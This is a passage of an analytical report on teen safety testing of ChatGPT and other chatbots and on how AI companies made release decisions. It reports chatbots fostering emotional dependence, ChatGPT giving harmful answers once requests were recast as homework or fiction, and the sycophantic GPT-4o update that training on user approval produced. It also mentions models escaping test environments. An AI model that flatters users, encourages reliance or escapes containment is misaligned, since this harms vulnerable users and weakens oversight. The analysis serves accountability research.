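On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of filters, instructions and features that ChatGPT turns on for accounts that appear to belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The nonprofit Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts just before the launch and again between August 25 and September 28, using more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them after the launch. Its report *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and described five main failures.

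A parent who links an account to a teenager's is supposed to get an alert from OpenAI if the teenager seems to be in danger. Outside testers opened more than a dozen linked accounts and, posing as teenagers in crisis, wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour. None of these accounts triggered an alert, but an older account, on which the testers had discussed such subjects for weeks, triggered two.

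ChatGPT also often failed to point users to help. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how ChatGPT answered those 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| Share of replies that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
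| Gave any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

With 201 prompts, a fall from 77% to 74% could easily be chance. The overall fall in hotline mentions is probably real, although mentions dropped from 63% to 3% on depression prompts and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm prompts, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use prompts. The teen settings may not have caused any of these changes, because OpenAI also updated ChatGPT's model in August and released GPT-6 Astra in September. Common Sense Media acknowledged that it could not separate the effects of the settings from those of the model changes. It also did not calculate how often its raters agreed.

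The third failure is the most relevant to emotional reliance. Under OpenAI's rules for under-18s, ChatGPT should not suggest that it has feelings, but its answers to 168 prompts about growing up and relationships hardly changed after the launch. When a tester wrote that friends were worried about how much they talked to ChatGPT, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT reliably suggested a trusted adult when the risk came from another person, but rarely did so when the concern was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

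The other two failures involved controls that users could get around. Parents can set Study Hours, during which ChatGPT is meant to tutor instead of giving answers, but a teenager can avoid this by deleting "@study" from a message. Testers using accounts registered to 19-year-olds wrote about middle school and gave their age as 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched the accounts to the teen version.

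Some protections held up. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, generally withheld self-harm methods and, in the clinicians' view, often gave sound advice.

While one tester was describing four days without sleep and hearing voices, ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two replies the user preferred. Some of OpenAI's preference data may therefore come from people in a crisis, who are poorly placed to judge what is good for them. The testers also saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, both in chats of more than 150 messages. None appeared in three-hour sessions spread over several chats, so OpenAI's figure for how often teenagers stop after a reminder probably misses many who spend hours in short chats.

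### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI told Fried (2026, *Not safe for kids*) that the tests did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work. It said it had deliberately made Study Hours easy to leave after consulting teenagers and education experts. It also said its system can take up to two weeks to estimate a user's age and applies some weaker protections in the meantime. Common Sense Media's age test lasted seven days, so it could not show that the system fails, though two weeks is a long time for a 13-year-old to use an adult account.

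On crisis referrals, OpenAI said its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s. Both findings could be right. The number of displays would rise if more teenagers used ChatGPT or asked it about drugs, even if ChatGPT had become less likely to name a hotline to a depressed teenager.

The most serious objection was that many of the new accounts had not finished linking to a parent's account. OpenAI told Common Sense Media that alerts start working only about three hours after accounts are linked, and added this to its help pages after reviewing a draft of the findings. Common Sense Media found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its conclusion but did not say how many accounts were in each group. If twelve accounts had been fully linked, the absence of any alert would rule out, with 95% confidence,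 an alert rate above about 22%. With four, it would rule out only rates above about 53%.

### Four simulated 13-year-olds

A smaller test that October avoided the linking problem. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, called the Center for Countering Digital Hate until this year, published it in the report *Safety Not Found*. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the researchers set up accounts for simulated 13-year-olds in the United States, Canada, Britain and Ireland, and linked each to a parent account at least a day before testing.

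The testers asked ChatGPT the same 30 questions about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and substance abuse from each account, and judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) harmful. They then spent up to 20 minutes trying to get a harmful answer in each of the other 71 cases, often by presenting the request as homework, research or fiction. ChatGPT eventually gave one in another 49 cases, bringing the total to 98 of 120 (82%).

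These results look very different from Common Sense Media's finding that ChatGPT generally did not facilitate harm, partly because the two groups defined harm differently. The researchers counted an answer as harmful if it contained enabling information, even if it also gave warnings or crisis resources, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026). They also used the free version of ChatGPT, while Common Sense Media did much of its testing on paid accounts. The 120 answers came from asking the same 30 questions on four accounts, which probably tended to fail on the same ones, so they are weaker evidence than answers to 120 different questions.

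OpenAI said that it was reviewing the findings and that the method is not applied consistently across AI products. The second point is a fair objection to ranking ChatGPT against its competitors on this evidence, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT gave such answers to accounts whose stated age was 13.

Of the four parents, the American and Canadian ones received no warning, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days. The British and Irish parents each got an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. Common Sense Media had inferred that alerts depend on weeks of account history, which these two alerts make less likely. They also lend some support to OpenAI's explanation about linking, but that explanation can't account for the missing alerts on the other two accounts. The alerts may work differently in different countries, but the pattern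 could also be chance, since two alerts assigned at random among four accounts would go to the British and Irish ones one time in six. OpenAI's reviewers decide whether to contact a parent, and nobody outside the company can see which conversations reached the reviewers.

### Are newer models better?

In 2025 the same group sent 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse to both GPT-4o and GPT-5, Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 43% of the prompts, and GPT-5, the newer model, gave harmful answers to more. Slides published by Better Internet for Kids (2026) also show that GPT-5 encouraged users to continue in 99% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's clinicians, however, found fewer undesired replies from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. They rated the October 2025 update of GPT-5, so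 the two comparisons may cover different versions of the model as well as different prompts.

Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) reported that chatbots had become better at handling explicit suicide and self-harm content. It still judged ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support, because the chatbots missed signs of other conditions, including eating disorders and psychosis. Transluce's much larger test found a similar pattern. Chatbots have probably improved most on the cases that are easiest to recognize and have drawn the most criticism.

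Stanford's short policy summary *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* reports that researchers at Stanford and other universities ran tens of thousands of tests on commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT. They concluded that chatbots do not reliably respond appropriately to people in crisis. The summary gives no failure rates, so readers can't tell whether chatbots fail in one crisis out of five or one out of 500. The difference matters because many people use chatbots this way. In a survey the summary cites, 24% of American adults had used language models for mental health.

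In 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested ten chatbots and found that eight helped users plan violent attacks in more than half of the tests. Perplexity and Meta AI helped in nearly every test, while Claude did best, according to Better Internet for Kids. The tests covered violence, so they reveal little about loneliness or dependence, but they show that different companies' chatbots can respond very differently to the same requests.

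### What can happen, and how often

Simulated users are good for showing that safeguards can fail, because one conversation is enough to prove it. In 2025, two child-safety groups tested Character.AI with accounts registered to children. Brinsa describes a bot, playing a 21-year-old, that kept making sexual advances after a researcher had given her age as 12.

It can't show how many children had similar conversations. For any type of dangerous question,

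share of conversations with a harmful answer = share that raise such a question × share of those answered harmfully.

Tests with simulated users estimate how often a chatbot answers a certain kind of question harmfully, but not how often real users ask one. At the 41% rate found in the four-account test, if one teenage conversation in 1,000 raised such a question, about one in 2,400 would contain a harmful answer. If one in 100,000 did, the figure would be about one in 244,000. Only OpenAI has the logs needed to tell which estimate is closer.

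Even the 41% may not apply to real teenagers, because the researchers wrote the questions. Adults playing a teenager in crisis may be more explicit than real teenagers, which should make the danger easier for ChatGPT to spot. They may also be more persistent, which makes a harmful answer more likely.

### How researchers could get better data

The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, reports that almost every researcher it has consulted about measuring AI's psychological effects lacks good data. The researchers want records of each anonymous person's conversations over time, ideally linked to facts such as age and loneliness scores.

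One remedy is for users to donate their chats. This doesn't require any company's consent, but donors are self-selected, which biases the data. Most of the conversations in WildChat, a large public collection of chats, are with obsolete models. A reader of the Center's essay pointed out that donation would also reveal little about children.

Researchers who lack real conversations to study can simulate users, as OpenAI does in some of its tests, and produce as many conversations as they like without exposing anyone's private information. But to find out whether the simulated users behave like real ones, they would need a large set of real conversations for comparison.

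The most promising remedy is probably to give outside researchers secure access to the companies' own logs. The Center points to Sentinel, a drug-safety system run by the US Food and Drug Administration. Hospitals and insurers keep their records, and researchers send in questions and receive only the answers. With a similar system for chatbots, researchers could learn, for example, how often people who began with homework questions were discussing loneliness three months later.

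Totals can still expose individuals. If someone asks how many users in a town showed signs of suicidal planning, then asks again with one person left out, the difference shows whether that person did. The system could prevent this by adding random noise to every answer. Noise of 10 or 20 would make one person's presence hard to infer and would hardly affect a count of hundreds of thousands, but it would distort counts of rare harms in small groups. Researchers would also have to accept a limit on repeated questions, since averaging many answers removes the noise.

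Privacy is the strongest objection to wider access, because people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. But keeping researchers out does not guarantee that chats stay with the company that collected them. Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Brinsa reports an opening bid of $10 million for a package that includes its users' chats. The bid depends on a court order that would allow the chats to be transferred without asking users again.

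Testers with ordinary accounts may break the company's terms of service if they disguise a request to get past a filter, and they could lose their accounts or even face a lawsuit. A legal "safe harbor" would protect them if they acted in good faith, for instance by reporting flaws promptly and leaving other users' data alone. If testers had to register their accounts, an independent body would have to hold the list, because the company could otherwise treat those accounts with special care. That body would also need a way to stop automatic systems from ending a test early. OpenAI paused the Irish account partway through the four-account test, and the researchers had to count the unfinished attempts as safe.

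Companies could also publish more themselves. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, scores AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition, from 58 a year earlier, though the researchers had added new questions and companies, which may account for part of the fall. The impact of models after release was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Because the index measures only disclosure, a company could score well without its product being good for people.

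### The AI Psychological Research Coalition

In October 2026, researchers who want to fill these gaps met at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill for the first conference of the AI Psychological Research Coalition. The organizers expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities, according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026). Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist who helped organize the meeting, had surveyed more than 2,000 middle schoolers in one US state, and two to four in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child.

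The participants agreed on seven research priorities: mental illness, including crises and deaths; thinking and learning; relationships; emotions and identity; overreliance; how people come to know and believe things; and child development. They also planned shared research infrastructure and a literature review that they will keep updating. The infrastructure could help the most, because a single team can rarely collect enough donated chats or follow enough people for years. However, the coalition can't make companies share their logs.

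### Who pays and who chooses the data

Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). In January 2026 it also partnered with OpenAI on a youth AI measure, according to its own announcement. Its testing institute bars current employees of funders from its advisory board, according to Teach Magazine. The institute gave ChatGPT its worst possible rating and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it, so the funding evidently did not secure a favorable rating. Funding could still affect which products the institute tests or how it words its findings. Someone without industry funding could check this by rerunning the same prompts on funders' and other companies' products.

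Company control over data is harder to check than funding, because outsiders can't see what is missing. The Center for Humane Technology warns that researchers have to trust that the data they receive are complete, and may hesitate to publish unflattering results if they want more data later. A company can bias the published record without falsifying anything. If it lets outside teams study ten possible effects but refuses access for two others that worry it more, all ten papers could be accurate and the record would still be too reassuring.

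Companies have good reasons to control access, and privacy is only one of them. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to publish what triggers a parental alert, but teenagers could use that information to avoid triggering one. Outsiders also make mistakes that a company is best placed to catch, as the dispute over linked accounts shows. These reasons justify secure systems and letting companies check facts before publication, but they don't justify letting a company decide which questions researchers may ask. An independent panel could make that decision under the same privacy rules.

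Critics of the companies have interests too. The Center for Countering Digital Harm says its research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The Center for Humane Technology advised the legal team of a family whose teenage son died by suicide after months of using ChatGPT, and it helped found the research coalition. A group that campaigns against a product may choose harder prompts or a broader definition of harm. Testers can address this concern by publishing their prompts and the full replies for others to judge, but they would need to withhold some prompts because a company could train its next model on the published ones.

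## How release decisions were made

Outside tests can show how a chatbot behaves after release, but they can't show what the company knew beforehand or who argued against releasing it. We have to learn that from staff, internal documents and the companies' own accounts of their mistakes.

### What internal evidence is worth

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, including executives, safety engineers and researchers, for the investigation that Khaleej Times republished. Some spoke with the company's approval, which gave them a reason to describe its decisions favorably. Others stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, so readers can't judge their motives. People who lost an argument may remember their warnings as clearer than they were, and worried employees are probably more willing to talk to reporters.

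The number of people who confirmed each claim matters more than the total of 40. Four employees described the A/B test behind the most notorious release, and three described an internal discussion of sycophancy, but only one member of the team that objected described the team's verdict.

A company's statements about its release decisions deserve more trust when they are unflattering. OpenAI, for example, has said publicly that it launched an update despite its testers' doubts, and it had little to gain by inventing that. Documents written at the time are free of hindsight, but someone still chooses which ones the public sees.

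Such evidence may become scarcer. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. They wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They are parties to the dispute, but if they are right, fewer people will be willing to speak to the next investigation.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

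In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that this was controversial, because researchers had cared whether a demonstration impressed people, not whether they kept using it. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

That month, engineers built many versions of an update to GPT-4o, each trained slightly differently. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and A/B tested them with some users. A version they called HH won. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to return the next day.

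OpenAI set out its review process in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The table combines that account with the Times's.

| Review step | What it examined | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly malicious use, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring versions |
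| A/B test | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Preferred, with more daily return |
| "Vibe check" by in-house experts | How the model felt to talk to | Slightly off |

None of these steps tested for sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not made that research part of the release process. OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy, since Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Having that test doesn't mean Anthropic ever held back a model because of it.

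The vibe check came closest to catching the problem. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and too lavish with praise. According to three employees cited by the Times, the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI, however, wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but never used the word in its formal feedback. The difference matters because OpenAI had a specific warning to act on in the Times's account, but only vague unease in its own.

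OpenAI said it had to choose between launching an update that had scored well and withholding it because of testers' subjective impressions. It launched the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was absurdly flattering. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

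The previous version, GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but Altman had just complained on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in math, science and coding. ChatGPT kept flattering some users through the spring and summer, at times with severe consequences. In August GPT-5, which was less validating, became the default.

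The quick withdrawal is therefore less reassuring than it looks. OpenAI withdrew HH within days because the public ridiculed its obvious and annoying flattery. It then put GG back, knowing it was also too sycophantic, though less obviously. If a chatbot gradually convinces someone that they are a genius, they are unlikely to complain about it.

### How approval tipped the balance

In post-training, OpenAI combines several reward signals, which score a model's replies on accuracy, safety, whether users like them and other qualities. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check, though each had looked beneficial on its own.

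A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 0.1 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering reply 0.3 higher. If the ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, training favors flattery when

0.3*w* > 0.1(1 − *w*), or *w* > 0.25.

Suppose *w* starts at 0.1 and two planned changes would each add 0.1. With either change alone, the frank reply still scores higher, but both together raise *w* to 0.3 and the model learns to flatter. Engineers who tested each change separately would not have seen the problem.

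OpenAI had also relied on users' approval before April. A Wall Street Journal report, quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, traced much of GPT-4o's popularity to training on head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked them. Engineers kept using the method in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe. The thumbs ratings may therefore have been only the last step in a longer drift toward pleasing users, which would explain why GG was sycophantic too.

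After the rollback, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over a model's personality or other behavior, even when A/B tests looked good and the evidence was hard to quantify. Its later record is mixed. In November 2025 it released GPT-5.1 Instant, although the failure rate on its mental health test had doubled since October. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone proposed blocking that release, because OpenAI has published no threshold for blocking a release.

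In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned for October, over researchers' safety concerns, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *OpenAI Canceled a Model That Didn't Quite Meet Its Own Bar* (2026). But in an earlier case, which involved security rather than users' well-being, OpenAI put its release schedule ahead of employees' concerns. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported, also in September, that two employees had raised an alarm months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organizations. Executives had told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time.

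### The Replika debate

OpenAI's staff had argued about emotional dependence long before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 the company sold access to its language model to other developers, including Replika, whose users create chatbot friends. Many users fell in love with their companions, according to Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI. The app grew quickly during the pandemic. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI, recalled that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote online that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts.

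Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicide and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. In memos and on Slack, she and others argued that letting Replika use the technology was risky. Colleagues replied that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content.

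Krueger told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She said this in 2025, after the harm had become public, but the 2020 memos and Slack messages would show what staff predicted. Her claim is strongest for dependence on companions. In the Times's account of the debate, nobody predicted that an assistant for homework and office work would also create dependence. The 2021 rule covered only adult content, so it did little about dependence, which can develop without erotic messages. OpenAI later planned to allow erotic conversations for adults.

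A researcher also warned of "sycophant models" in 2021. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, told a Times columnist that it loved him, and OpenAI's staff again discussed how models might manipulate people. But OpenAI did not study its own users' emotional attachment until 2024, when outside testers of ChatGPT's new voice told it "I'll miss you" as their sessions ended.

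### The break reminder

That study, by OpenAI and MIT, linked heavy use to worse outcomes. It appeared in March 2025, when Altman began to receive strange emails from users. According to the MIT Media Lab's copy of the Times investigation, safety researchers then proposed a break reminder but weren't sure how hard to push the product team for it, and some colleagues doubted the study. OpenAI launched the reminder on August 4, at least four months after the study came out, and announced it in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The pop-up asked whether it was a good time for a break and offered two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful".

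The skeptics were applying a standard suited to a scientific claim to a simple pop-up that OpenAI could remove at any time. They had a point about the study, since people had chosen for themselves how much to chat. But a useless reminder would have made some users click a button, while each month of delay would have kept a useful one from people in very long sessions.

The company had asked for much less evidence before launching HH. A small A/B test of whether people liked the model was enough for the company to release it to 500 million people. Both times, the people worried about harm had to prove their case, while those who wanted to ship the model or leave the product unchanged did not.

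### Code Orange

In its August announcement, OpenAI also wrote that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But it did track whether users came back daily, weekly or monthly, which it took as evidence that ChatGPT was useful. Return visits are a better guide than minutes, since someone who gets a quick answer and leaves satisfied counts as a success, but HH had done well on this measure.

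In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack said he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. According to Quartz, OpenAI ranks such drives yellow, orange or red by urgency. In early December Altman raised this one to red. He wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable and more personalized, even if other products had to wait.

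Different kinds of growth would count equally toward a goal of 5% more daily users. Some of it could come from new customers or from people who found another use for the product, which doesn't necessarily mean more dependence. But existing users could also supply the whole increase by using the product slightly more often. If the average weekly user opened ChatGPT on 4 days a week, raising that average to 4.2 would be enough.

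In mid-October Altman said that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and OpenAI soon let customers choose a friendlier personality. In November it released GPT-5.1 Instant, which it described as more conversational but which scored worse on emotional reliance. The timing is suspicious, but no published document connects that decline to the memo, and OpenAI's October update greatly improved its safety scores in the same month as the Code Orange. The company was trying to make ChatGPT both safer and more appealing. The memo set a numerical target and a deadline for daily use, and the Times reports no equivalent for users' well-being.

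Commercial pressure on OpenAI continued. The drive did not bring ChatGPT to a billion users on schedule, and the company was still struggling with subscriber cancellations in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

Meta's staff wrote risky behavior into the company's rules, whereas OpenAI's main failure was that nobody had measured a known risk. In August 2025 Reuters obtained "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when training Meta's chatbots. It allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but forbade describing children under 13 as sexually desirable, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.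 Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, but admitted that the company had enforced that policy unevenly. The passages seem unlikely to have been a simple slip, since several departments had signed off on them. More testing against these standards would not have exposed the problem, because a chatbot that flirted with a child would have passed.

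Other internal documents show that staff had objected. New Mexico's attorney general obtained them through a lawsuit, and DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes them. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that it was neither advisable nor defensible to offer adults romantic chatbots that portrayed minors. Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed. According to notes from a February meeting, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed". In March one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the AI group had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

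Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents in the filing. The employee was passing on what other managers had said about his decision, which is weaker evidence than a message from him. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking and said the same documents show that he opposed explicit chatbots for younger teenagers and romantic chatbots that portray minors. One February message does report those views. It is therefore less certain that he personally rejected parental controls than that safety staff wanted them and did not get them.

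Meta announced parental controls in October 2025, about 19 months after that exchange. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide while it built a version limited to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies, according to *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026). Staff had raised many of these concerns two years earlier. The difference this time was that journalists had published the rules and politicians had reacted. US Senator Edward Markey, for example, wrote to Meta urging it "again" to keep minors away from its chatbots.

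### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI acted sooner than Meta and went further. On October 29, 2025, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by November 25. Until then they could chat for at most two hours a day, a limit that would shrink over the following weeks (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. The change affected about 10% of the company's 20 million users.

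Character.AI's stated reason for banning teens was unusual because it concerned the product's effects rather than its content. SiliconANGLE's *After a death and lawsuits, Character.AI will ban teens* (2025) reported that the company cited questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". A chatbot that never writes anything forbidden might still be bad for a 14-year-old who spends every evening with it. A company that accepts this can't rely on tests of individual replies to make its product safe for children.

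Character.AI cited no measurement of such an effect. In its announcement, quoted by The American Bazaar, the company wrote that removing open-ended chat was right given the questions people had raised about teenagers' use of the technology. It was also facing several lawsuits, including one over a teenager's suicide, and the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating how its chatbots and those of six other companies affected children. The change may have been a sincere precaution, a response to legal risk or both.

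Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing the company, called the change a "good first step" but worried about cutting off young users who had become dependent. The later study of disrupted companionship by Do and colleagues supports her concern, since it found more loneliness after changes where companies didn't help users through the transition. Jain also objected that the change left adults with a design that encourages dependence.

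The company filed for bankruptcy a year later, on October 12, 2026. In court papers quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it blamed high costs and possible liabilities from lawsuits and dealings with regulators, not its protections for teenagers. Its finances had long been speculative. Investors valued it at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue, and a $2.7 billion deal in 2024 brought its founders back to Google, which paid that sum, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Still, competitors may hesitate to follow a company that gave up a tenth of its users and then failed. The company warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the adults who remain will lose their characters too if no buyer keeps the platform running.

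### The case for learning by release

Companies have a serious argument for releasing products before they know the effects. Some effects depend on uses that people invent only after release. After the HH episode, OpenAI wrote that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year earlier. It also wrote that real-world use helps it notice subtle problems such as a change in tone.

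Delaying a release can also harm people. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer bad replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. If a regulator had required a six-month trial before GPT-5's release, hundreds of millions of people would have spent those months using the more dangerous model. This is probably the best argument for quick releases, because the old version is not a safe default if nobody tested its effects either. The argument applies most clearly to an update that fixes a known fault.

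A company can learn from a release only if it looks for the right things. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of distress, and it learned of the trouble from emails and public complaints. Its claim that personal use was new is only partly convincing, since its staff had debated emotional dependence in 2020.

A company cannot always undo a release. Going back to an old model does not repair the damage to someone's marriage or savings, and withdrawing a model gets harder once users are attached to it. OpenAI removed HH after about four days, to general relief. But when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, which had been in ChatGPT for 15 months, some users said they felt they had lost a friend, and OpenAI made concessions to them.

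### Testing first, as with medicines

Before a new medicine goes on sale, its maker usually has to show in randomized trials that the benefits outweigh the risks. There are good reasons to ask the same of chatbot makers. The company profits from the product and is best able to test it, so it seems fair to require it to produce the evidence. A trial before launch can also compare users with people who don't yet have the product. Participants also know they are taking part, unlike HH's users. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

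A medicine stays the same after its trial, but OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks. At that pace, two newer versions would have come out before a six-month trial of one version ended. A chatbot also has no single purpose to weigh its risks against. The same model might help one person learn Spanish and encourage another person's delusion.

Drug trials are also often too small to detect rare harms, so regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval. They would have to monitor chatbots after release for the same reason.

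Trials before launch make the most sense for a few large decisions, such as adding a humanlike voice, introducing companion characters or opening a product to children. A company could test the feature once instead of testing every version of the model behind it. Meta's companions for teenagers were a strong candidate for such a trial. Its safety staff had already objected, the users were minors, and a delay of several months would have done them little harm.

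### Staged release

In a *staged release*, a company gives a product to a small group first and widens access only if set conditions are met. This keeps much of the speed of learning from a release but limits how many people a bad version can reach. OpenAI tested HH on a small group in an A/B test, but apparently had no condition that would stop the launch if the behavior team objected. Such a condition would have kept HH from the public without requiring any statistics.

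OpenAI has since planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try some updates before launch. They can describe what bothers them, but they are unlikely to be typical users. To estimate how often an update does harm, the company needs to give it to randomly chosen users and compare them with an equally large control group that keeps the old version.

The groups also have to be large. Suppose 5 in 10,000 users have a serious crisis in a given month for reasons unrelated to an update, and the update adds 1 more per 10,000. With *n* people in each group, the updated group will have 0.0001*n* more cases on average, and the difference between the two counts will have a standard error of about √(0.0005*n* + 0.0006*n*).

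| People per group | Expected crises, old version | Expected crises, new version | Excess in standard errors | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50 | 60 | 1.0 | 16% |
| 300,000 | 150 | 180 | 1.7 | 38% |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 600 | 3.0 | 85% |

A test with 100,000 people per group would miss this harm about five times out of six. Even if both groups had exactly 50 crises, the result would be compatible with up to about 2 extra crises per 10,000 users, or roughly 235,000 a month among 1.2 billion people. A company that passed this stage could honestly report no significant increase, but that would be little evidence that the update was safe. The smaller stage is still worthwhile because it would catch a much larger harm. If the update doubled the crisis rate, the excess would be about 4 standard errors.

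With a million people per group, OpenAI would probably detect the smaller harm, and the new version would lead to about 100 extra crises among the people who had it. Releasing the update to all 1.2 billion users at once would lead to about 120,000 extra crises in the same month.

The measurements would be harder in practice. If a classifier caught every person in crisis but also wrongly flagged as many healthy users as there were people in crisis under the old version, the excess with a million users per group would fall from 3.0 to 2.2 standard errors. A company that checked the results every day and stopped at the first significant difference would raise many false alarms, so companies should decide in advance when to check and what result would halt the release.

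Each stage also has to last long enough for the harm to appear. HH went from its first general users to everyone in two days, which is long enough to notice absurd praise but not a delusion that builds over weeks. The company could still discover a slow harm by keeping a control group on the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one, though this would not protect the first users.

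## Boards, advisers and research teams inside the companies

Someone, whether a board, a committee or a research team, must have the authority to enforce a rule that halts a risky release when colleagues want to launch. Whether they would use that authority to protect users depends on who appoints them, what they see, what they can stop, and whether their job includes considering effects on users.

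### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

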